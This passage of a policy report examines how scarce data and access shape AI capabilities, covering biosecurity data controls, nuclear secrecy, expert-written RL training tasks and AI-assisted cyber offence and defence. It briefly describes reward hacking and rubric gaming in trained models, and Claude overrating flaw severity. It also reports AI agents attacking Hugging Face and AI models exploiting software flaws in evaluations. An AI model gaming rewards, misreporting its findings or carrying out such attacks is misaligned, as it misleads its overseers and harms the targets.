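
Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. A blog post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), tests this exemption against events in 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus enters cells, and vaccine developers used such data to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. To avoid delaying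 this work, an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and it might not have met by then.

An automatic rule could avoid that wait, for example by lifting restrictions as soon as a health agency confirms that a new virus is spreading between people. But data that researchers publish during an outbreak stays public afterwards, so each use of the rule would permanently reduce the amount of data the controls protect. Governments could instead approve vaccine developers and public health laboratories in advance and give them immediate access in a secure environment. This would work only if the environment were already running and foreign laboratories could use it, because an outbreak may begin anywhere.

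### Controlling the tools instead

Governments and developers could also restrict the finished models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, divides these tools into four risk levels. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level, but to use one at the highest level, people would have to identify themselves and show that they need it for a specific project.

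The checks would be lighter for people who use a tool through an API, an interface that sends requests to a model on the developer's computers. For instance, someone who wants a full copy of a medium-risk tool would need to give a reason, but an API user would only need to be identifiable and legitimate. The developer can watch for suspicious requests through the API and cut a user off, which is impossible once the user has a copy. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only non-commercial researchers can get the model's parameters.

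Outside controls matter more for biological models than for chatbots because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a biological model can't recognise a user's intent or refuse a request. People have to decide who may use it and for what.

Carter and Butchello also show that controlling the tool may not be enough. If a model's code and training data are public, a skilled person with enough computing power can build an equivalent without the developer's permission. But if the model depends on unpublished data, restricting that data limits who can reproduce it. Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck for pathogen-related tools and treat new experimental data as a reason to rate a tool as higher risk.

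Data controls could work even when some developers ignore safety rules. There are many developers around the world, but most of the data in the higher levels comes from the United States, according to the summary of a *Scaling Laws* podcast by Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026). The US government could therefore influence much of this data by attaching conditions to NIH grants or passing a law. But if another country began producing and publishing such data, American rules would lose much of their effect.

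Unlike the data levels, tool controls can reduce the risk from models trained on data that is already public. But they depend on many small decisions by academic developers, some of whom lack the staff to check users year after year. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that such checks would favour well-known institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Data controls could have the same problem, since a researcher without a recognised employer may struggle to get approval to use either the tools or the data.

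### What governments have done

As of November 2026, no government appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels or an equivalent mandatory system. Euronews (2026) reported in February that no universal framework regulated these datasets, and the US measures announced since then mostly address other parts of the problem.

In September, members of Congress introduced a bill that would treat systems holding genetic data as critical infrastructure. As National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes it, the bill would direct a federal agency to protect these systems but doesn't set out levels of access to dangerous pathogen data. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a January bill that would control physical materials instead of data,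 by making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers.

Under a new US policy on high-risk biological research, researchers, institutions and agencies must assess the most dangerous projects before the government funds them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. An experiment that the government declines to fund may never produce any data to protect. But then legitimate researchers can't use the results either, whereas the data levels would let them.

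Meanwhile, the US government is putting much more money into sharing scientific data. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, aims to speed up research with AI systems trained on large scientific datasets. By July 2026 it included 20 federal agencies and more than $5 billion in commitments, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The National Science Foundation is spending $100 million on datasets prepared for AI, and one of the mission's challenges is to expand biological discovery through data and automated experiments. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported in November that the mission's head, Darío Gil, had set out a vision of an "Internet of Science".

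Congress is also considering a single entry point to high-quality biological data (Ripon Advance, *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*, 2026). Judd (*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, 2026) says American biological data is highly siloed, which holds back science and security. Judd proposes managed access as part of the solution.

These plans don't necessarily conflict with the data levels. Most of the data they cover would be at level 0, and existing laws on privacy and national security still apply to the rest. The Genesis Mission's shared platform brings together data, computing power and AI tools, so with the right safeguards it might provide the secure environment that small laboratories can't afford. But its automated experiments could produce functional data much faster than before, and agencies would have to decide how to protect the dangerous part before releasing the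 data. If the control system were introduced a few years late, much of that data would already be public.

### Nuclear secrets as an older test

The United States has restricted nuclear weapons data by law since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act uses the term "Restricted Data" for information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons and about producing the material for them. Most other government information is secret only if an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, so people call it "born secret". The Biosecurity Data Levels would likewise apply from the start of a project, although they would give many more outside researchers access.

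Legal controls have not always kept weapons information secret. Spies had already passed much of the design of the first American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In 1979, the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the writer had based on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The courts therefore never fully settled how far the law can restrict information that private citizens work out for themselves.

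From 1964 to 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore in California tested how much it helped to keep bomb designs secret. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might build a bomb next. Three young physicists with recent doctorates, usually working two at a time, tried to design a working nuclear bomb from public sources. They had no experience with weapons and no access to secret designs. The physicists later said the laboratory's experts had told them that their design would have worked, with an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

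The experiment suggests that secrecy about designs is a weak barrier against capable physicists, even without modern computers or AI. But these physicists had help that real outsiders would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced weapons designers who knew the secrets estimated the result. They therefore got something like functional data without building or measuring anything.

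They also never had to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, manufacture the parts or assemble a bomb, so the experiment didn't test how hard it is to get the material or to gain the practical skill that comes from making things. For a country seeking its first bomb, the main obstacle may well have been the nuclear material, in which case better design knowledge would have helped it little.

Restricting data might work better in biology than in this case, because biologists often have to measure things, whereas the physicists could calculate a great deal from reliable equations. But if data controls fail in the nuclear case, governments can still control nuclear material, which takes large and expensive plants to produce. Biological work needs no comparable plants, so preventing biological weapons would depend more on data controls.

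Restricting data from real nuclear explosions may be a stronger barrier than restricting designs. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the last in 1992, and its laboratories now check their computer simulations against the records. They need those records because simulations rely on approximations, and calculation alone can't always show how accurate the approximations are. A country without such records could create its own only by exploding bombs, which the CTBTO's monitoring network would probably detect unless the explosions were very small.

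This data probably matters less for a simple first weapon than for advanced ones. The design of the Hiroshima bomb had never been tested in a full nuclear explosion before its use. A laboratory that wants to change a modern warhead, or predict how it will age, needs much more precise answers.

AI could make the old test records more useful. The Department of Energy oversees the laboratories that hold them, and it also leads the Genesis Mission. One of the mission's newer challenges is to use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components. No public study seems to show how much worse AI would be at this work without the records. A laboratory could find out by giving them to one model and not to another, but it would almost certainly keep the result secret.

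## Paying experts to create the missing data

AI companies pay lawyers, doctors and scientists by the hour to write down how they would handle a difficult case and what separates a good answer from a bad one. If a skill lags only because nobody has recorded that judgement, paying experts to record it can remove the bottleneck. This works for a lot of professional knowledge, but not for data that isn't for sale, such as America's nuclear test records.

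### From an expert's judgement to a trained model

Suppose a developer wants a model that is better at mediating ceasefires. It first recruits mediators, often through a company that keeps a large pool of experts, such as Mercor, Surge AI or Handshake. At Mercor, an AI system interviews applicants and staff review the results, according to Fortune (2026).

Each mediator then writes tasks. One might give the model both armies' positions and private briefing notes and ask it to propose terms for a buffer zone. Tasks are only worth buying if they are hard. Mercor's experts look for cases that the current model gets wrong and then correct its answer, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS. The corrected version can serve as a reference answer.

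The mediator also writes a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer must do. A grader can check whether an answer "gives each side a way to report violations", but "is fair" is too vague. Another language model usually does the grading, because a thousand tasks with sixteen attempts each produce 16,000 answers.

For work with many steps, engineers build a reinforcement-learning environment. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Surge AI built to imitate the customer-support desk of an online computer-parts shop. It contains over 2,500 linked records, such as orders and warranty policies, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. An environment for mediation might contain simulated delegations, a map and a mailbox.

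The model then tries each task many times. In Mehta and colleagues' method, an attempt's reward $r_i$ is the share of rubric criteria it meets. The training compares this with the average reward $\bar r$ of all attempts at the same task. In the usual version of the method, each attempt gets the value

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

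A good task is therefore difficult but possible for the model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, report that buyers often want the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent attempts.

Finally, the developer tests the model on tasks that were not in its training data. Ideally, different mediators write these tasks, because a model can also score well by learning the habits of the people who wrote its training tasks.

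### What the work costs

Mercor's sales show how quickly this market is growing. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said then that the latest month's sales had reached $250 million, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

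These figures include what Mercor pays its experts, which is about two thirds of the total. Developers of general AI models supplied about 91 percent of the revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the next year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026. Even a large budget for expert data is therefore small compared with the cost of computing.

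Pay varies a lot by profession. Most of the rates below come from Dagens PS, and the two Surge figures come from Al Bayan's Arabic article *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*.

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Average AI trainer across the industry | $31 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60–150 |
| Average expert at Mercor | $111 |
| Doctors at Mercor | $110–250 |
| Management consultants and investment bankers at Surge | $300–500 |
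| Venture capital partners at Surge | up to $1,000 |

Mercor's average was $86 in January, according to Fortune, so it has risen by more than a quarter within the year. Foody claims demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, and rare software tasks cost $20,000. Environments cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis. One interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program.

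Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task. Reusing the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay for good tasks, since a bad one wastes the computing power spent on it. The company sells such tasks, but the arithmetic is reasonable if its assumptions hold.

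### Gains in the field that the buyer pays for

Purchased data can improve a model at the work the data covers. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks from their simulated shop. Its pass rate on 150 other tasks from the same shop rose from 25 to 37 percent. At the prices Barber and Denain found, 1,000 tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million.

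The best commercial model that Mehta and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 31 percent of the tasks. A modest purchase may therefore have made an open model better than the leading commercial ones at this job, although the two results may come from different sets of tasks. All the researchers worked for Surge, which sells environments like this one.

Pass rates on such tests look low partly because one missed criterion fails the whole task. A model that meets each of ten independent criteria 91 percent of the time passes only

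$$0.91^{10}\approx 39\%.$$

The strongest model scored a similar 40.4 percent in June 2026 on another Surge benchmark, described in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026). A failed answer may still be nearly right, which is good enough for a first draft of a treaty but perhaps not for the final text.

### Do the gains carry over to other fields?

GLM 4.6 also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percent on three outside tests. But all three involve using software tools, and one covers customer service for retailers, so they closely resemble the purchased tasks.

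Independent tests on more distant fields are less encouraging. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percent in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 percent in other fields. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 percent in its own field and lost 23 percent elsewhere, while a mathematics model improved in both.

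Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different field. Training on mathematics helped with coding and vice versa, but neither helped with subjects such as law and medicine. Training on those subjects helped with mathematics and coding, but training on one such subject helped little with another.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry. In the study, some models trained on ordinary chat requests with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They improved at mathematics and coding almost as much as models trained on mathematics. But models rewarded by a program that checks whether answers are correct soon stopped improving at open-ended tasks.

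If this pattern holds for large models, the heavy spending on coding and mathematics will do little to improve mediation, and someone will have to pay for mediation data separately. That would fit the contingent world better than the deep one. But Hu and colleagues tested models of at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models might transfer more of what they learn. Even some small models transfer skills. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters got markedly better at algebra after training on games.

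General progress can also overtake purchased data. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge, told reporters that he writes problems he expects no model to solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour. Buying data in such a field may bring a skill forward by only a few months, though it may do so by much more in a field where developers spend little.

### Learning from records of experts at work

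Experts can't always explain what they do, so the rubrics they write may miss part of their skill. A language model could instead look for patterns in records of their work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring.

The study used excerpts from real online lessons for children in the first five years of school. Each excerpt ends with a child's mistake, such as answering 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2. Earlier researchers had asked expert teachers to write the reply they would have given. They had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned the tutors' answers into a three-step framework for responding to mistakes.

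Cho and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 excerpts, with replies from both novices and experts, and asked it to work out how the experts think. It listed steps such as acknowledging the child's effort before correcting the mistake. The researchers then randomly assigned people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to five groups. After excluding those who failed an attention check or ignored instructions, they had 456 participants, each of whom replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

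| Guidance that novices received | Average points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without excerpts | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from excerpts, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from excerpts, with no limit | −0.09 |

Novices given the unrestricted steps from GPT-4o scored about as well as the experts, and significantly better than novices given the experts' own framework. Nearly all of their lead over the other novices came from higher scores for caring. The difference in usefulness was only about 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Around 60 percent of the replies from novices with the GPT-4o steps opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", which is easy to teach.

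GPT-4o seems to have learned more than politeness from the excerpts, though. When it wrote the replies itself, its steps led to more useful replies than general advice on correcting students did, although the overall scores were about the same.

Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of replies. Their overall ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (rank correlation 0.71), but their usefulness ratings agreed less (0.54). Nobody measured whether the children would have learned more. GPT-4o also scored some of its own replies above the experts', which could mean that it is a better tutor or that its scoring favors its own style. A second scoring model from another company gave similar results, so this bias is probably not the whole explanation.

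Model quality mattered too. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, got no benefit from the same excerpts. This fits the evidence from fine-tuning that general ability helps a model use specialised data but does not supply that data.

A similar study of mediation could avoid using confidential transcripts by asking experienced mediators to watch a role play, stop it at a difficult moment and write what they would say next. A model might then learn a habit they had never mentioned, such as summarising the angrier side's view first. It couldn't learn from anything that wasn't recorded, such as a conversation in the corridor.

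### The cost of 2,000 mediation cases

Suppose a foundation wants 2,000 simulated disputes, each with private instructions for both sides, a reference settlement and a rubric. If a case takes 25 hours of expert time and experts earn Mercor's average of $111 an hour, their pay comes to

$$2{,}000\times 25\times 111\approx 5.6\text{ million dollars}.$$

The foundation would pay more than this if it bought through a company like Mercor, where about two thirds of the price goes to the experts. The hourly rate also matters a great deal:

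| Hourly rate | Paid to experts | Total price if experts get two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $3.0 million | $4.5 million |
| $111 | $5.6 million | $8.3 million |
| $150 | $7.5 million | $11.3 million |
| $1,000 | $50 million | $75 million |

Training on the cases would add about $4.8 million to the cost by Mechanize's estimate, though training a smaller model would cost much less. The cases would cost about 1.4 percent of what Mercor took in during the first half of 2026, at the average rate.

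Twenty-five hours is not much time, since three former diplomats who spend eight hours playing a single negotiation would use 24 of them. The buyer also needs time to check the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easily but struggled to control quality, and one wondered how to make sure contractors weren't simply using language models to write the tasks.

Finding enough experts could be harder in this field. The project needs 50,000 hours, or 200 hours from each of 250 mediators. Commercial mediators are common, but far fewer people have negotiated a ceasefire, and many of them have busy jobs. The foundation might ask a small group of peace mediators to design the hardest cases and check the rest.

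Language models could write some of the rubrics more cheaply. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 3,000 tasks with model-written rubrics. The model did better than rival systems trained on roughly ten times as much data. But the tests covered research questions and exam subjects that models already know a lot about. In mediation, a model's rubric might only repeat the conventional advice it already knew.

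### Shortages that remain after the purchase

AI developers can pay experts for professional judgement that the experts are able and allowed to write down. A former ambassador can invent a border dispute, explain why she would wait a week before proposing a withdrawal, and mark ten answers by that standard, but she can't lawfully include the secret cable from which she learned to wait.

Experts can teach a model some lessons from secret work by inventing cases. The ambassador could write one in which a commander stops returning calls because he is consulting his superiors. But a case too close to real events may reveal them, so her old ministry would want to review it. Commercial suppliers are also a security risk. Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026, and Meta reportedly paused its work with the company afterward. A government that wants cases based on real secrets would probably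 have to produce them itself.

Purchased cases also go out of date, so the model still needs access to current reports every time someone uses it.

Paying experts for data can capture only part of a physical skill. An experienced technician could write excellent tasks on why a cell culture died, and a model trained on them might give novices better advice. But in the study by Hong and colleagues, most novices who had a workable plan for the DNA task still failed to complete it. Hiring the technician to do the work solves the buyer's problem but doesn't give the model the skill.

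Tasks that nobody can grade are the hardest case, because a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training with ordinary rubrics raised a small model's score for covering the requirements from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for giving appropriate answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The untrained model had scored well on appropriateness partly by giving cautious answers that missed most requirements. With better-designed rubrics, coverage rose to 35.0 and appropriateness fell less, to 36.8.

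A mediation model might similarly learn to put monitors, a hotline, a timetable and an amnesty into every proposal because rubrics often reward them. In a real negotiation, one side might walk out over the amnesty. Barber and Denain's interviewees worry most about a related problem, reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task.

Buyers can partly check whether a model has just learned the preferences of the experts who trained it. For example, one group of mediators could write the training rubrics, and a second group from a different tradition could grade the finished model without seeing the rubrics. If the second group sees no improvement, the model has probably learned the first group's preferences. If both groups approve, the model has learned something that mediators broadly agree on, although they could all be wrong about what makes peace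 last.

### Buyers with opposite aims

Foundations and governments could use this market to develop coordination skills that companies neglect. Developers mainly buy tasks that resemble paid office work, and few customers pay for help with ceasefires. No foundation or government seems to have publicly reported a large purchase of mediation data, so this idea is untested, but a large foundation could easily afford one.

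A foundation has no reason to want exclusive rights, which make tasks four to five times as expensive, so it could offer the finished cases free to every developer. Developers would still need computing power to use them, and might decide not to. The foundation could also train an open model itself. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that a buyer who starts from a capable open model needs only a fraction of the resources that leading developers use. Foody sells this service, but Mehta and colleagues' result suggests that the approach can work for a narrow job.

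The data could also help the wrong people. A model that learns to infer the worst terms each side would accept is as useful to a government that wants to push its opponent to those terms as it is to a mediator.

A state weapons programme could follow the same steps as the foundation. Several million dollars is a small sum for a state, and the programme may already employ the experts, so it could have them write tasks in secret. Doing so might preserve some of the judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi expected to disappear when weapons designers retire. A small group would have more trouble, because the right experts are rare and anyone it approached might report it to the police.

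Commercial buyers may also pay for part of what a weapons programme needs. Alignerr, another supplier, pays chemists with doctorates up to $200 an hour to train models. Drug companies have good reasons to want models that understand chemistry and biology, and some of that knowledge is also useful for weapons. Peace mediation has no industry of comparable size behind it, so without intervention, the market is likely to fund the scientific skills first.

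But paying experts for their judgement probably provides less of what a weapons programme lacks. It would still need materials, people who can do the physical work and, for a new pathogen design, measurements that no expert can supply from memory. A mediator mostly reads, listens, judges and writes, so well-made cases could cover much more of that work.

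## Whether scarce data and access favour states and defenders

A small group with money can hire experts, but it can't easily buy a government's secret files, a bank's network logs or a laboratory's unpublished measurements. This suggests an optimistic argument. If scarce inputs hold AI skills back, states and defenders should get those skills first, because they have the inputs. The argument has three premises:

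- States and defenders hold the scarce inputs.
- Attackers can't easily obtain them.
- The inputs matter more for defence than for attack.

Computer security is a good place to test them because attackers and defenders already use AI there, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### What defenders know about their own systems

A company has the source code of its own programs, while a criminal often has only the finished program and must work backwards from it. The company's logs record ordinary activity, so a model can detect unusual activity, such as an accountant's computer copying customer files at three in the morning. A map of the network shows which machines hold those files.

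An intruder can learn some of this from inside the network. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models that started with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models completed 28.5 steps on average. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test didn't measure how much good logs would have helped defenders.

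Much of the world's software is open source, so attackers can read the code too. For this software, the defenders' advantage is mainly that they can change the program.

### Early access to the strongest models

Since 2026, some defenders have also had models that other people can't use. In April of that year, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use them first.

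OpenAI runs a larger programme with looser limits on who can join. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced its extension to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for security work. In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under the name Daybreak. According to CyberScoop, Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker safeguards than the commercial version, for tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red offers a model trained more specifically to find flaws and test attacks on them. Security firms can use these models for their customers, but *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the customers don't get direct access.

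Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. OpenAI has published no results for the Daybreak partners, but TestingCatalog relays the company's claim that its code-scanning system has helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws.

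Both companies are reporting on their own products. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. AISI's independent tests of the model count against his denial, because they showed one of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had observed, but his criticism about the missing details is harder to answer.

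### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Early access protects people only once the flaws it uncovers are fixed. Besides working with its partners, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic says the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had only just begun and that it had probably missed some fixes. But it also says many maintainers are overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

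Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the project's public ledger after nearly five months. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, and the ledger listed 202 of them as fixed. That comparison is a little unfair because many of the findings are minor or unconfirmed. Of the findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn, maintainers had fixed about 9 percent. Anthropic's dashboard lists 421 fixes, and Garrity, who works for a security company, could not reconcile that number with the ledger's. He also found that Claude overrates the severity of flaws. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

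Companies fix their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to fix over 2,100 flaws, even though it ran on a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies not having to go through volunteers. The limit here seems to be the number of people with the time and authority to change the code, which neither secret data nor a better model increases.

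A fix can even help attackers before it protects anyone. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code some time before users receive the update, and a careful reader can work out the flaw from the correction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model anyone can download, turned such corrections into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at about 1,000 dollars per attack.

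### How long the head start lasts

Early access stops being an advantage once an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has the same skills. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and its developer can't cut them off. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, defenders can therefore use the time before open-weight models catch up to prepare.

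AISI measures the lag between open and closed models by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI does something similar with its capability indexes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the lag on Epoch's cyber index, and Epoch AI has also published the lag for general ability.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
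|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch's general index | best available, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

AISI's range for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, so the window may be getting shorter. The true lag may also be slightly shorter than these figures, because AISI didn't try to maximise the open-weight models' performance.

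A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, and the leading US models, with their safeguards switched off, scored 76.2 percent. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

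AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If they match it at the usual pace, the window for those models will likely close between August and November. Garrity checked the ledger near the start of that period, when maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws they knew about.

The same skill may also cost much less to use by the time everyone has access to it. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

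Open-weight models help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right, since an AI company can adapt its defences far faster than a hospital.

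### Stolen and leaked data

Thieves have often obtained restricted information. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer working for a Dutch company, copied designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan used the designs in its bomb programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and stole confidential documents on a covid-19 vaccine, some of which later appeared online.

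Sometimes the weakest point in a company's security is a customer's password. In 2023 attackers accessed the genetic and ancestry data of millions of customers of the testing company 23andMe. According to the Belfer Center, they used credential stuffing, which means trying passwords leaked from other websites.

These cases show that neither a government nor a laboratory can count on keeping a dataset to itself for decades. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not discover the theft for months and can never be sure of having found every copy. We can't use these cases to estimate how often thefts succeed, because they leave out the successful thefts that nobody noticed and most of the failures.

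The damage from a theft depends on how quickly the data goes out of date. A stolen network map loses value as the company replaces its machines, and yesterday's satellite image is little help in finding trucks tonight. But a measurement of how a mutation changes a virus stays true, and a centrifuge built to a 1970s design can still enrich uranium. Leaks therefore do more lasting damage to data bottlenecks than to access bottlenecks. Unfortunately, much of the data needed for weapons work stays useful, while defenders and negotiators often depend on information they have to keep renewing.

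One of the most damaging leaks in computer security exposed a hacking tool built by a state. The US National Security Agency had found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for years without telling the company. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. A month later an attack called WannaCry used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many of the hospitals had not installed it.

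### Whether the inputs help defence more than attack

Even inputs that both attackers and defenders have may help one side more. To study what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws. In both models, extra investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

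A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability $p$, independently of each other, and the defender fixes a share $f$ of the flaws it finds. The share of all flaws that the attacker knows about and can still use is

$$p(1-fp).$$

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half |
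|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 9% | 49.5% |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed. Later it helps the defender, who has by then found and fixed almost all of them. In general, the turning point comes at $p=1/(2f)$, so if the defender fixes no more than half of what it finds, the turning point never arrives and better tools for both sides always help the attacker. The fixing rates in Glasswing's open-source work were well below half, though they should rise with time.

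The calculation also shows why a head start is valuable. If the defender finds 90 percent of flaws while the attacker still finds only 10 percent, the attacker can use 1 percent of all flaws when the defender fixes every flaw it finds, and 5.5 percent when it fixes half of them.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine the related question of when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain little from publication if they would have learned the same thing anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain a lot if an effective remedy exists, many people will work on it and the remedy is easy to distribute.

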